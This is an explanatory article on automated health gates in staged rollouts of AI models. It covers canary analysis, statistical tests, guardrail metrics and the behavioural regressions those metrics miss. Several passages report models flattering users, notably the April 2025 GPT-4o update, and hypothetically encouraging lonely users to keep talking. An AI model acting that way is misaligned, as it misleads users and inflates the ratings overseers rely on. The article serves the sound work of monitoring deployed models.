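# Automated health gates in staged AI model rollouts, and the behavioural changes their metrics miss

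## What a health gate decides in a staged rollout

A staged rollout, also called a progressive rollout, releases a change in steps to a growing share of users or traffic. Software companies adopted the practice because no test reproduces everything that real users do, so some faults appear only in live service. A fault that reaches one user in a hundred does far less damage than one that reaches all of them. Companies that run AI models now update them in much the same way. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude keeps its name while the company replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or changes the software around it.

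At each step of a staged rollout, a large service often uses a health gate, a rule that decides from measurements whether to advance the new version to more users, hold it at the current step or roll it back. The biggest companies make too many changes for people to do this by hand. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) reported that Google's shared checking service evaluated hundreds of thousands of production changes every day. Such gates were developed for ordinary software, where the main worries are crashes and delays, but a language model's answers can get worse without either.

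### One update, from prepared tests to full release

Suppose a company has a new version of a chat assistant ready. Before any user sees it, the company runs an offline evaluation, in which the new version answers a large set of prepared prompts. The company scores the answers against known solutions or with a model judge, a second language model that grades them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Alongside these tests, the company runs safety evaluations that can block a launch, and experienced staff spend time talking to the model.

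The gate at this stage compares scores with thresholds. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a four-week trial on more than 20 internal releases of a language-model application. One score, evidence coverage, measured how well the application cited its sources. The target was 80%, and the rollback threshold was 70% of that target, or 56%. The first two runs scored 50%, so the gate rejected them.

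The next stage is shadow traffic, in which the new version answers copies of real requests but users see only the old version's answers. *Shadow tests*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a hosted service in which the operator compares the two versions' latency (response time) and error rate, and can log the unseen answers for later study. This catches a server that crashes under real load at no risk to users. It works less well for conversations, because a user's second message replies to the old version's first answer, and the test doesn't show how the user would have replied to the new version's.

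Real exposure begins with the canary, the small group of users, requests or servers that gets the new version first. Our company uses 1% of traffic for this. arc42, a reference site on software architecture, puts the usual share at 1–5%. For changes to a model's instructions, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10%, and monitoring latency, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours.

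A comparable control group stays on the old version while the canary runs. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's guide to running reliable services, explains that the two must run at the same time because comparing this week with last weekend mostly measures how people's habits differ between those periods. The gate also has to measure each group separately. If a new version fails on 20% of requests, the error rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point when that version serves 5% of traffic, and by 0.2 points when it serves 1%, which can be mistaken for normal variation.

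For the first small step, Google prefers the plainest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Larger steps follow, perhaps to 5%, 25% and 50% of traffic. At each step the version must run for a minimum time, called a soak period, before the gate may advance it. With more traffic, the gate can use measurements that vary a lot or change slowly, including users' opinions of the answers. A company may also run an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions on live users. OpenAI ran its A/B tests on a small number of users before the general rollout, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

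At full release, all traffic moves to the new version. AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* describes a final waiting period at this stage, during which an alarm still sends all traffic back to the old servers. The system shuts those servers down only after this period ends. From then on, there is no control group, and rolling back takes longer. When OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, the full rollback took around 24 hours.

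### Three outcomes and two errors

A health gate can apply a simple rule to a guardrail metric, a measurement that must not get worse by more than a set margin even if the change has a different goal. Let *d* be the canary's value minus the control group's, on a metric where higher is worse, and let *m* be the margin. The gate uses a statistical test to compare *d* with *m*. It rolls back if *d* is clearly above *m*, advances if *d* is clearly below *m*, and holds if the data cannot yet separate the two cases.

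Systems divide this work differently. Google's service returns PASS, FAIL, or NONE when it could not reach a verdict, and a separate tool then continues the rollout, reverses it or alerts a person. Davidovič and Beyer explain that the service deliberately gives no confidence score, because the rollout tool would need its own rules for acting on one. They also stress that the service tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, not whether the system is healthy. A fault that both versions share will therefore pass.

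A gate can let a harmful change through (a false advance) or halt a harmless one (a false stop). With a fixed amount of data, moving the threshold makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the canary has handled 1,000. A harmless new version will produce about 10 errors, and a harmful one that doubles the failure rate will produce about 20. Both counts vary by chance and their ranges overlap, so 15 errors could come from either version. The table gives the chance of each mistake for a gate that rolls back when the error count exceeds a cut-off and otherwise advances. The figures assume that errors occur independently and come from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events.

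| Roll back above | False stop of the harmless version | False advance of the harmful version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 errors | 21% | 4% |
| 15 errors | 5% | 16% |
| 18 errors | under 1% | 38% |

More data makes both wrong decisions less likely. With 4,000 requests and a cut-off of 57 errors, the chance of each falls below 1%. But collecting the extra requests means exposing more users to a version that may be harmful, or exposing the same number for longer.

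Experience at Google suggests that false stops can do more harm than delaying a release. Google warns that a noisy canary process can lead operators to ignore it or switch it off. Enough false stops can also lead to a false advance. Davidovič and Beyer explain that their service learns what is normal for each system from past releases, so an engineer who assumes a false alarm and keeps retrying a dangerous release will eventually teach the service to accept it.

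### What a standard gate watches, and what it leaves to people

Datadog's *Progressive Rollouts and Canaries* describes a health gate that companies can buy ready-made. Datadog sells monitoring software, and its customers choose the guardrail metrics for each rollout, such as error rate, latency and long task count (how often a slow operation ties up an application). The software compares users who get the new version with users who do not. If it finds a statistically significant change for the worse, it pauses or stops the rollout, depending on which the customer chose beforehand. For metrics drawn from a sample of recorded requests, it waits until the sample is large enough to support a decision.

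Customers can also set a guardrail on the average of any number they attach to those records. That number could be a score of answer quality, but the customer has to produce it. Other tools start from a similar list of metrics. *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to the open-source release tool Spinnaker, recommends monitoring latency, errors and saturation (how close a system is to its capacity limit).

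In *Implement rollout and safe rollback mechanisms*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency advises federal agencies to automate the return to the last stable version for critical failures they have defined in advance. For any other failure, a person must analyse the problem and decide what to do. This advice is part of a technical standard the agency announced in July 2025. Its June 2026 *Agentic AI addendum*, which covers AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, leaves the earlier provisions in force.

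The division is sensible when somebody has noticed the failure. A model that has become slightly too agreeable is unlikely to match any failure on the predefined list, so a person has to make the decision, and that person first needs some sign that the model has changed.

### What can change a model's behaviour

Changes to at least six parts of a deployed system, not just the model, can alter what users read. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has documented faults in five of them across two reports, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

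- Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model itself. Every further round of training changes them.
- The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's words. A line that Anthropic added to make Claude less wordy also made its programming work worse.
- Default settings include how much a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered this default in Claude Code, its programming assistant, and users reported that the product felt less intelligent.
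- Sampling code picks each next word, or piece of a word, from the probabilities that the model computes. A rewrite at Anthropic exposed a fault that sometimes discarded the most probable choice.
- Request routing sends each request to one of many servers. Some of Claude's requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs, and the answers suffered.
- The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and conversation history. A bug in Claude Code's harness kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, which left it forgetful and repetitive.

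The weights did not change in those five cases, so a company that runs its gate only when it ships a new model would not have checked any of them. Ordinary software has the same problem. Google attributes most of its incidents to releases of new programs or new configurations. For AI systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, recommends logging the exact version of the model, the prompt, the code that connects the model to its tools, and the policy in force. An engineer can then at least tell which part changed before the complaints began.

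### Why a bad answer counts as a successful request

A web server attaches a status code to each reply. Code 200 means the request succeeded, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed. Gremlin's *What are the four Golden Signals?*, a software vendor's introduction to monitoring, defines the error rate of a simple web application as the number of requests that end in any code other than 200. The code does not measure whether the content is accurate. If an assistant invents a court case, the reply still carries a 200 and takes about as long as a true one would.

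Engineers know about this gap. FireHydrant's *4 SRE Golden Signals (What they are and why they matter)*, from another vendor, counts a 200 response with inaccurate content as an "implicit" error. But to count such errors, a program must be able to recognise the right answer. That is easy for a service that looks up prices, the example in Google's chapter. Even there, Google ranks status codes and latency as the best metrics, although its list of candidates includes correctness. An open question about a user's health or career may have no stored answer to compare with.

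A behavioural regression is a change for the worse in what a model says or does while the service runs normally. For example, a shop's assistant used to tell customers that refunds take ten days, but after an update it says three. Every reply arrives on time with an HTTP 200 status, and the shop learns of the change when customers complain.

Evidence from running services suggests that people find many such faults before automated monitors do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that humans reported 38.3% of the incidents, and that users were often the ones to identify invalid output. Of the incidents that automated monitors raised, 11.0% were false alarms. These monitors covered services already in operation and did not control rollouts, so neither figure is an error rate for health gates. But they show that this kind of monitoring can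 both miss real faults and raise false alarms.

A company that wants its gate to account for the content of answers usually has to use a proxy metric, an easily measured stand-in for what it cares about. For example, a company that wants useful answers counts thumbs-up ratings because its logs don't record usefulness. If a new version praises every business plan it reads, the ratings can rise while the advice gets worse.

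Developers relied on such measures before language models existed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) observes that research on canary releases concerns software judged on engagement or system metrics. A flattering model can do well on both, since it responds as quickly as an honest one and people may enjoy using it more. When OpenAI A/B tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which turned out to flatter users, the people who tried it seemed to like it.

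## Statistical gates built for ordinary software, up to 2022

Most of the statistical methods behind health gates come from streaming and cloud companies. Netflix wanted to judge a single release automatically. Microsoft had hundreds of releases under way at once and needed to know which one had caused a fault. Spotify had to turn many metrics into one decision. All three measured things that a program can count or time, so their methods only partly carry over to language models.

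### Kayenta: one canary against a fresh control group

Google and Netflix released Kayenta as open-source software in 2018. It grew out of Netflix's internal canary system and works inside the release tool Spinnaker. Kaul and Phillips write in *Introducing Kayenta* that the operator typically starts six copies of the program at the same time, three in the canary and three in the control group. A newly started program often behaves differently from one that has been running for weeks, so comparing the canary with long-running copies would confuse the effect of the update with the effect of a recent start.

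Kayenta collects the metrics the operator has chosen and passes them to a component called the judge. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the judge's default method. For each metric, the judge runs a Mann-Whitney U test, which pools the values from both groups, ranks them, and checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher. Because the test uses ranks, it doesn't require the data to follow a bell curve, and one extreme value has little influence.

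The judge fails a metric only if two conditions hold. The 98% confidence interval it computes for the typical difference between canary and control must lie wholly outside a tolerance band around zero, and the size of the change must exceed a limit that the operator chose. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, the canary's latency is 23% above the control group's and the limit is 20%, yet the metric passes because the measurements vary so much that the interval extends into the tolerance band.

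Kayenta passes a metric unless the data clearly show that it got worse, so thin or noisy data raise the risk of wrongly advancing the new version.

The judge then computes the percentage of metrics that passed in each group and takes a weighted average of these percentages as the overall score. The rollout continues if the score is high and is reversed if it is low, while a score in between can go to a person for approval. If all ten metrics are in one group and one fails, the score is normally 90. But an operator can mark a metric as critical, so that a severe enough failure sets the whole score to zero.

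By default, a metric without data is left out of the score. A group of metrics with no data counts as 100, although the canary fails if half or more of all its metrics are empty. If a team adds a metric for answer quality and the program that produces it breaks, the canary can therefore pass without any check on quality, unless the team has chosen the setting that treats missing data as a failure.

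### Gandalf: which deployment caused the fault?

Kayenta compares one canary with one control group, but Microsoft's cloud service Azure had more than 300 deployments a day. About 45% of its clusters (groups of servers) received several in one day, so a rise in crashes could come from any of them or from failing hardware. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Azure built to trace such faults to a deployment and stop that deployment. In its own account of the system, Microsoft says its more than 200 datacentres produced more signals than any person could reason over.

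Gandalf first turns raw error messages into fault signatures by stripping out details such as the identity of the customer's machine and grouping messages with similar text. It then uses the past 30 days of data to forecast how often each signature should occur in each hour, and flags any count more than four standard deviations from the forecast.

The next step links the fault to a deployment. When a fault occurs on a server, Gandalf records a vote against every component that the server had recently received. It also records a veto for every component that arrived only after the fault, since an update can't cause a fault that came before it. Gandalf adds up the votes from all servers according to how long after the deployment each fault occurred. The score for a component is

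S = Σ wᵢ · log( (Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1) )

where Pᵢ is the number of votes within time window *i* and B is the number of vetoes. The four windows cover one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the deployment, with weights wᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A window raises the score only if its votes are more than twice the vetoes. Faults that were already common before the update therefore count for little.

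When several updates reach the same servers within hours, timing alone leaves too many possible causes of a fault. Gandalf therefore also calculates what share of all the servers with the fault had received a given component in that period, and ignores the component if the figure is below 80%. It also gradually lowers the scores of old deployments so that a recurring fault isn't always blamed on the same past update. Finally, a classifier trained on earlier deployments makes the go or no-go decision from the number of servers, clusters and customers affected.

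This analysis runs in two versions at the same time. The fast version covers the hour before and after each deployment and reaches a decision in about five minutes. The slow version covers 30 days and takes about three hours, because some faults develop late. In one case, an update to networking software left old firmware on one type of hardware, where it conflicted with a new driver. Servers crashed between 24 and 72 hours after the deployment, so a one-day soak period would have ended before the first crash.

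Li and colleagues report that over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the servers that host customers' virtual machines. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 92.4%, and its recall, the share of bad rollouts it caught, was 100%. For the services that manage those machines, they report 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall.

The reported recall figures look better than the evidence behind them. The 100% means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so a harmful update that got through and did less damage would not count as a miss. For the management services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of 39 bad rollouts, a recall of about 95%. The reported 99.8% matches, and may come from, the share of the roughly 1,200 deployments in which Gandalf did not miss a fault.

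Even 95% is a strong result for faults that leave a trace in the logs. Of the two faults Gandalf missed, one had incomplete logs and the other produced only generic timeout errors. Gandalf also relied on engineers, who could weight each error signature from 0 to 100 by how much it mattered. When Li and colleagues removed these custom weights for new faults, recall fell by 73.2%. A chat assistant that gives a fluent but wrong answer produces no error message, so there would be no signature for engineers to weight or Gandalf to count.

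People also had to believe the alarms. When Gandalf stopped an update to the service that allocates computing resources, the team judged from past experience that the errors were irrelevant, and the release manager overrode Gandalf's decision. Gandalf stopped the same update again at the next stage. This time the team investigated, found that the update was at fault, and had time to prepare a fix before the rollout reached the main production regions.

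### Why repeated checks cause false stops

The Mann-Whitney test in Kayenta is a fixed-sample test, which means its error rate holds if someone decides in advance how much data to collect and then runs the test once. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers at Netflix ran such tests several times during a canary to try to catch faults early.

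But each extra check raises the chance of mistaking random variation for a fault. Suppose the two versions are identical and the test has a 5% error rate. At any single check, the canary will look significantly worse or better in about 5% of cases. The measured difference drifts up and down as data arrive, and a gate that rolls back at the first significant result will end the canary even if the difference would have disappeared ten minutes later.

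Lindon and colleagues measured the effect of repeated testing in a simulation. They drew data for both groups from the same distribution, so any alarm was false, and tested after each new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of 100 runs, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, another standard comparison of two distributions, did so in 64. Both tests had a nominal error rate of 5%. Their own sequential test raised no false alarms in the 100 runs.

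### A test that developers can check at any time

The sequential test uses a different definition of "worse". Earlier sequential tests compared averages, which can hide a serious fault. One of Netflix's main metrics is PlayDelay, the time between pressing play and the start of the video. Suppose every start takes two seconds on the old version, while on the new one nine starts in ten take one second and the tenth takes eleven. The average is still two seconds, but one viewer in ten may now give up.

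Lindon and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution, using stochastic ordering. Let F_A(x) be the share of starts on the old version that take at most *x* seconds, and let F_B(x) be the same share for the canary. The canary counts as no worse if F_B(x) is at least as large as F_A(x) for every *x*. In the example, all of the old version's starts finish within two seconds but only 90% of the canary's do, so the canary fails. If a canary meets the condition, its expected penalty is no higher than the old version's for any penalty that never falls as the wait gets longer. Engineers therefore don't have to agree on how much worse an eleven-second wait is than a two-second one.

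The gate has to estimate both curves from a limited number of observations. It draws a confidence band around each estimate, which is a strip that contains the entire true curve with a chosen probability. For a single look at *n* observations, the radius of the strip (its distance above and below the estimate) is

ε = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

where α is the permitted chance of error. For unlimited looks, Lindon and colleagues use a wider strip that the statisticians Steven Howard and Aaditya Ramdas derived:

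ε = 0.85 · √( (ln ln(e·n) + 0.8 · ln(1612/α)) / n )

With probability at least 1 − α, the true curve stays inside this second strip at all sample sizes simultaneously. A developer can therefore check the results after each observation and stop once they are clear.

Since there are two curves, each gets half of the permitted error, and α/2 takes the place of α in the formula. If both groups have *n* observations, the band on the difference between the curves has radius *r* = 2ε. Call F_A(x) − F_B(x) the shortfall at *x*. It is how far the canary falls behind in the share of starts that finish within *x* seconds. The gate then follows this rule:

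- It rejects the canary as soon as the observed shortfall at any *x* is greater than *r*.
- It accepts the canary once the largest observed shortfall plus *r* is below a tolerance τ.
- Until one of these happens, it keeps collecting data.

The developer sets τ to the largest shortfall that would not matter in practice. Without this tolerance, a test of a harmless canary would usually run forever, because no amount of data can prove that two versions are exactly equal. The tolerance also limits how long the test can last, because once *r* has shrunk to half of τ, any observed shortfall is either above *r* or small enough to accept. With a tolerance of five percentage points and a 5% error rate, the gate reaches that point at about 52,000 observations per group.

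Netflix tried the method on two real faults, with an error rate of 1%. In the first, a change to the app made videos start more slowly, which the test detected after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the data showed that the median PlayDelay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the second, a bug stopped videos from playing at all on several types of device. PlayDelay covers only videos that start, so it could not reveal this fault. The test instead compared the gaps between successful starts in each group, and detected the fault after 11.08 seconds.

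Lindon and colleagues say the existing fixed-sample approach would have needed at least 30 minutes. The gain is large, but the evidence for it comes from only two faults at a company with enormous traffic. Estimating how often the test lets a faulty release advance would require many more releases, including some with faults that the test missed.

Continuous checking also requires more data. With 10,000 observations per group and a 5% error rate, the band on the difference has a radius of about 0.030 if the gate checks once and 0.057 if it can check any number of times. Narrowing the second band to 0.030 would take more than three and a half times as much data. This matters little for severe faults. A shortfall of 50 percentage points becomes detectable at about 120 observations per group, while one of five points takes about 13,000.

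In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren advise companies to choose a method partly by whether their data arrive in batches or as a continuous stream. A gate that receives one batch of user ratings a day doesn't need a test that stays valid when results are checked after every rating, so it can use one that needs less data.

### Rare behaviours, named and unnamed

With a test that compares whole distributions, nobody has to predict how a language model will go wrong, but many behavioural regressions affect too few responses to shift a distribution much. Suppose an update raises the share of responses that encourage a user's false belief from 0.1% to 0.5%, a change of four responses in a thousand. If the gate uses a general metric such as response length, the distribution can move by at most 0.004, and it won't move at all if the altered responses are as long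 as before.

To detect a shift of 0.004, the band on the difference needs a radius of about that size. Lindon and colleagues give the sample size for a single look as

n = 2 · ln(4/α) / r²

With α = 0.05 and *r* = 0.004, this comes to about 548,000 responses per group. At that size, the observed shift would exceed the radius only about half the time, so a reliable gate would need somewhat more responses.

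If someone has named the behaviour in advance and can count it, the gate can use a standard test for the difference between two proportions. This test needs about 2,900 responses per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at a two-sided error rate of 5%. The table shows how long each method would take on a service that handles a million responses a day and serves 1% of them from the canary, with a control group of the same size.

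| Method | Responses per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Band on the whole distribution, unlimited looks | about 2.1 million | 210 days |
| Band on the whole distribution, one look | about 548,000 | 55 days |
| Test of one named behaviour, one look | about 2,900 | 7 hours |

The difference is so large because the band has the same width at every point on the curve. It therefore has to be wide enough for the middle, where about half of the responses lie on each side and random variation is large. The share of responses with a rare behaviour varies far less, so a test aimed at that behaviour can use a narrower margin.

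A gate can also check a named behaviour continuously. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) provides a test for counted events such as errors. The test uses only which group each new event comes from, not when it occurs. If the canary and the control group are the same size and behave alike, each event is equally likely to come from either. This holds even when traffic doubles in the evening, because the rise affects both groups. The test that Netflix used for successful video starts lacks this protection because it assumes that the pattern of gaps between events stays stable, which is reasonable for 11 seconds but doubtful over a day on a rarely used device.

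Lindon and Malek's test updates the odds that the groups differ after each event, and the gate stops when the odds pass 1/α, or 20 to 1 for an error rate of 5%. In the example above, about five in six of the flagged responses would come from the canary. If 16 of the first 19 do, the odds are about 27 to 1 with the simplest starting assumptions, and the gate stops. Collecting 19 flagged responses takes about 3,200 responses per group on average, so continuous checking of a named behaviour needs fairly little traffic.

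Both calculations assume the gate detects the behaviour without error. A crash leaves an unmistakable record, but a person or a model judge has to read a response to tell whether it encourages a false belief, and either can be wrong. Someone also has to think of the behaviour before the rollout begins.

### Many metrics, one decision

A company that tries to measure every behaviour it fears soon has many metrics, and each one adds another chance of a false stop. If a harmless version has a 5% chance of failing each of twenty independent checks, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of failing at least one. Real metrics often move together, which lowers this figure. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed false-stop rate by the number of checks. Each of the twenty then runs at 0.25%, which keeps the overall chance of a false stop to at most 5%. However, every check then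 needs stronger evidence before it can stop a real fault.

Kayenta's scoring reduces the effect of false failures. At 98% confidence, up to a third of harmless canaries would have at least one false failure among twenty independent metrics. But if all twenty are in one group, a single failure lowers the score by only five points. A real fault that shows up in just one metric also lowers the score by five points, unless the operator has marked that metric as critical.

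Spotify built a more explicit rule into its testing platform in early 2020. Spotify (2020) distinguished success metrics, which a change should improve, from guardrail metrics. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg later set out the mathematics in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024). The complete rule uses four types of metric and sets four conditions, all of which a change must meet before Spotify recommends releasing it.

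| Type of metric | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one metric has clearly improved |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | For every metric, the data rule out a decline as large as the margin |
| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash | No metric has clearly got worse, including the two types above |
| Quality | Whether the two groups have the planned sizes | No test shows that the experiment itself is faulty |

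The guardrail condition reverses Kayenta's burden of proof. An ordinary test for harm, which Spotify calls an inferiority test, assumes that the new version is harmless and stops it only if the data show otherwise. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new version is worse by the full margin and lets it through only if the data rule this out. With very little data, the first test nearly always passes a change and the second nearly always holds it back. The tolerance τ in Netflix's sequential test works in the same way as the non-inferiority margin, because the canary is accepted only if the data support accepting it.

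The stricter test needs much more data. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of requests and the company will accept a rise of up to 0.2 percentage points. With an error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of clearing a harmless version, the gate needs about 31,000 requests in each group. Halving the margin quadruples this to about 122,000. Spotify's *guardrail metric*, a help page for its testing platform, recommends that new teams start with inferiority tests, because these don't require deciding how much decline to accept.

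Schultzberg and colleagues show that guardrails tested for non-inferiority need no Bonferroni correction against false advances, because a new version must pass every test to advance. If a version breaches the margin on one guardrail out of ten, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. Its chance of passing all ten is no higher, and adding guardrails can only lower it.

The danger is that a harmless version will be held back, since it also has to pass every test. Adding guardrails without adding data makes this more likely. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics*, a shorter account of the same work, gives an example in which each test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless version. If the guardrails are independent, such a version clears all of them 33% of the time when there are five, and only 11% of the time when there are ten. To keep an 80%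 chance of clearing all ten, the company must cut each test's chance of failing a harmless version from 20% to 2%, which takes about 2.2 times as much data per metric.

Requiring the same guardrails for every team also keeps individual teams from skipping them by accident. Spotify does this for the home screen of its mobile app, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025.

Margins can also miss regressions that build up over repeated releases, because a gate normally compares each new version with the one just before it. Lindon and colleagues mention a strong concern at Netflix that small regressions accumulate and eventually spoil the service. If ten releases each make a metric just under 1% worse, they can all pass a 1% margin, yet the metric ends up almost 10% worse. To catch this, a gate would also have to compare each release with a fixed older version.

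## Early language model services and the signals they added, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, OpenAI offered developers dated copies of its models, called snapshots, which let outsiders compare newer versions with older ones. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the results remain a clear early record of how much a hosted model could change in three months while keeping its name and answering every request.

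| Task given to GPT-4 | Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000 questions) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", a simple arithmetic puzzle (500) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions the model should decline (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions (1,506) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Code passes tests unedited | 52.0% | 10.0% |
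| Questions that need several Wikipedia passages | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its score on prime numbers rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, for example.

Many of GPT-4's losses came from changes in how it followed instructions. The prime-number prompt asked it to think step by step. In March it wrote out the steps, averaging 638 characters, but in June it wrote about four characters, usually just "No". When Chen and colleagues left out the request for steps, the March version scored only 59.6%. In the programming test, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs passed, up from 52% in March.

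### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT models get worse at generating code and performing other tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy on that set fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between the March and June versions. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then tried 500 composite numbers. Their *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the original test included only primes, this change in guessing looked like a collapse in mathematical ability.

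They distinguished capability, which a model acquires in its long and expensive first training, from behaviour, which a company adjusts regularly through cheaper fine-tuning. They thought the study showed that behaviour had changed but gave no evidence that capability had been lost. They also objected that the programming test counted the formatting marks as failure without checking whether the code was right.

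Chen and colleagues answered both objections in their revised version, the source of the table above. They added the corrected code scores and made half the numbers composite, and GPT-4's score still dropped from 84% to 51%. The two tests probably disagree about the March version because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, including even numbers, which the March version could reject. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in the range, about 95% of which have a factor below 30.

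The revised figures still fit the Princeton account, since a model that has stopped writing out its steps may be able to do so under another prompt. Showing that a model had lost an ability would require trying many prompts and failing with all of them. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

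The distinction matters less for a health gate than it did in the public argument. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that either kind of change can harm users about equally, because a prompt or program that used to work stops working. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI said in 2023 that most of its metrics had improved but some tasks might get worse, and that its evaluation methodology "isn't perfect". It also kept the March snapshots available for longer.

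Hosted models have continued to change under fixed names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### The nonsensical answers of February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce gibberish, and users posted screenshots of it, as Gizmodo reported. A language model writes by choosing numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) explains that an optimisation introduced a bug in this step. The low-level programs that do the model's arithmetic gave slightly wrong results on certain configurations of graphics processors, so the model chose words that made no sense together.

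In its first public notice, posted at 11:40 p.m. by the status page's clock, OpenAI said it was investigating reports of unexpected responses. It did not mention an automated alarm. OpenAI had identified the problem seven minutes later and was monitoring the situation by 12:59 a.m. It declared the service normal at 7:14 a.m., about seven and a half hours after the first notice.

Gibberish is easy to recognise once somebody reads it. A few test questions with known answers would probably have exposed this fault, but only if they ran on the affected hardware. A company that tests a release on one configuration and serves it on several can miss faults that occur only on the others.

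### What a gate can read besides errors and delays

Developers can't list every change in advance. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI on what training produces: "often we don't exactly know what will come out." The table lists nine signals, from the answers or people's reactions to them, that can reveal an unexpected change. The times are approximate and depend on traffic.

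| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | A harmful change it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Share of requests the model declines | With the answer | The model answers as often as before but gives worse advice |
| Output length | Words or characters per answer | With the answer | The assistant gives a wrong medicine dose in the same number of words |
| Format validity | Share of answers that a program can read or run | Within seconds | Generated code runs but has a security hole |
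| Regenerated answers | How often users ask for another attempt | Seconds to minutes | A confident falsehood that users believe |
| Abandoned sessions | How often users leave a conversation unfinished | Minutes to hours, after a set period of silence | An assistant that encourages lonely users to keep talking (the signal improves) |
| Thumbs ratings | Share of rated answers that users liked | Days or weeks in a small canary | Flattery (the signal improves) |
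| Side-by-side preference | Which of two answers people choose | Hours to days | A polished answer with an invented source (the signal can improve) |
| Fixed test prompts | Score on prepared questions | Minutes to hours | A fault on a topic that the prompts leave out |
| Model judge | Share of answers that a second model flags | Minutes to hours | An error that the judge also makes |

#### Refusals, length and format

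A program can compute the first three signals for every answer, so they suit the earliest and smallest step of a rollout. Refusals are hard to count automatically. A search for "sorry" misses polite evasions, and Chen and colleagues found automatic labelling so difficult that they read every answer to the sensitive questions themselves.

GPT-3.5 answered almost all of the opinion-poll questions in both March and June 2023, so its refusal rate hardly moved, yet 27% of its opinions changed. Random variation explains only part of that change, since two runs of the same version disagreed on 2.8% of questions in March and 7.0% in June. An overall refusal rate can also stay flat because two changes cancel out, for example if a model declines more harmless requests and fewer dangerous ones.

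A change in the length of answers is a reason to read some of them, but it doesn't show whether they got worse. GPT-4's answers on prime numbers got shorter as its accuracy fell, while in the programming test its output got 20% longer and a larger share of the underlying code was correct.

Whether a format failure is harmful depends on who receives the answer. A person reading code in a chat window may welcome the marks that GPT-4 added in June, but a program that runs the code will crash. The Wikipedia task showed the opposite of the programming result. In one example, GPT-4 found the right answer in March but did not follow the layout the surrounding software expected, so the software returned an error. A format check would have caught that failure, but it does not test whether a well-formed answer is true.

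#### What users do and what they choose

Every user produces regenerated answers and abandoned sessions, so collecting these signals takes no extra effort, but their meaning is uncertain. A user may ask for a second answer because the first was wrong or because they want more ideas, and may leave because they gave up or because they got what they needed.

Thumbs ratings are more explicit but much rarer. Suppose users rate 1% of answers, and an update lowers the share of thumbs-up ratings from 90% to 88%. A gate needs about 3,800 ratings for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at a 5% error rate. A canary that serves 10,000 answers a day would take 38 days to collect them. If the new version served a quarter of a million-answer-a-day service, it would take about a day and a half, but far more people would have the new version by then.

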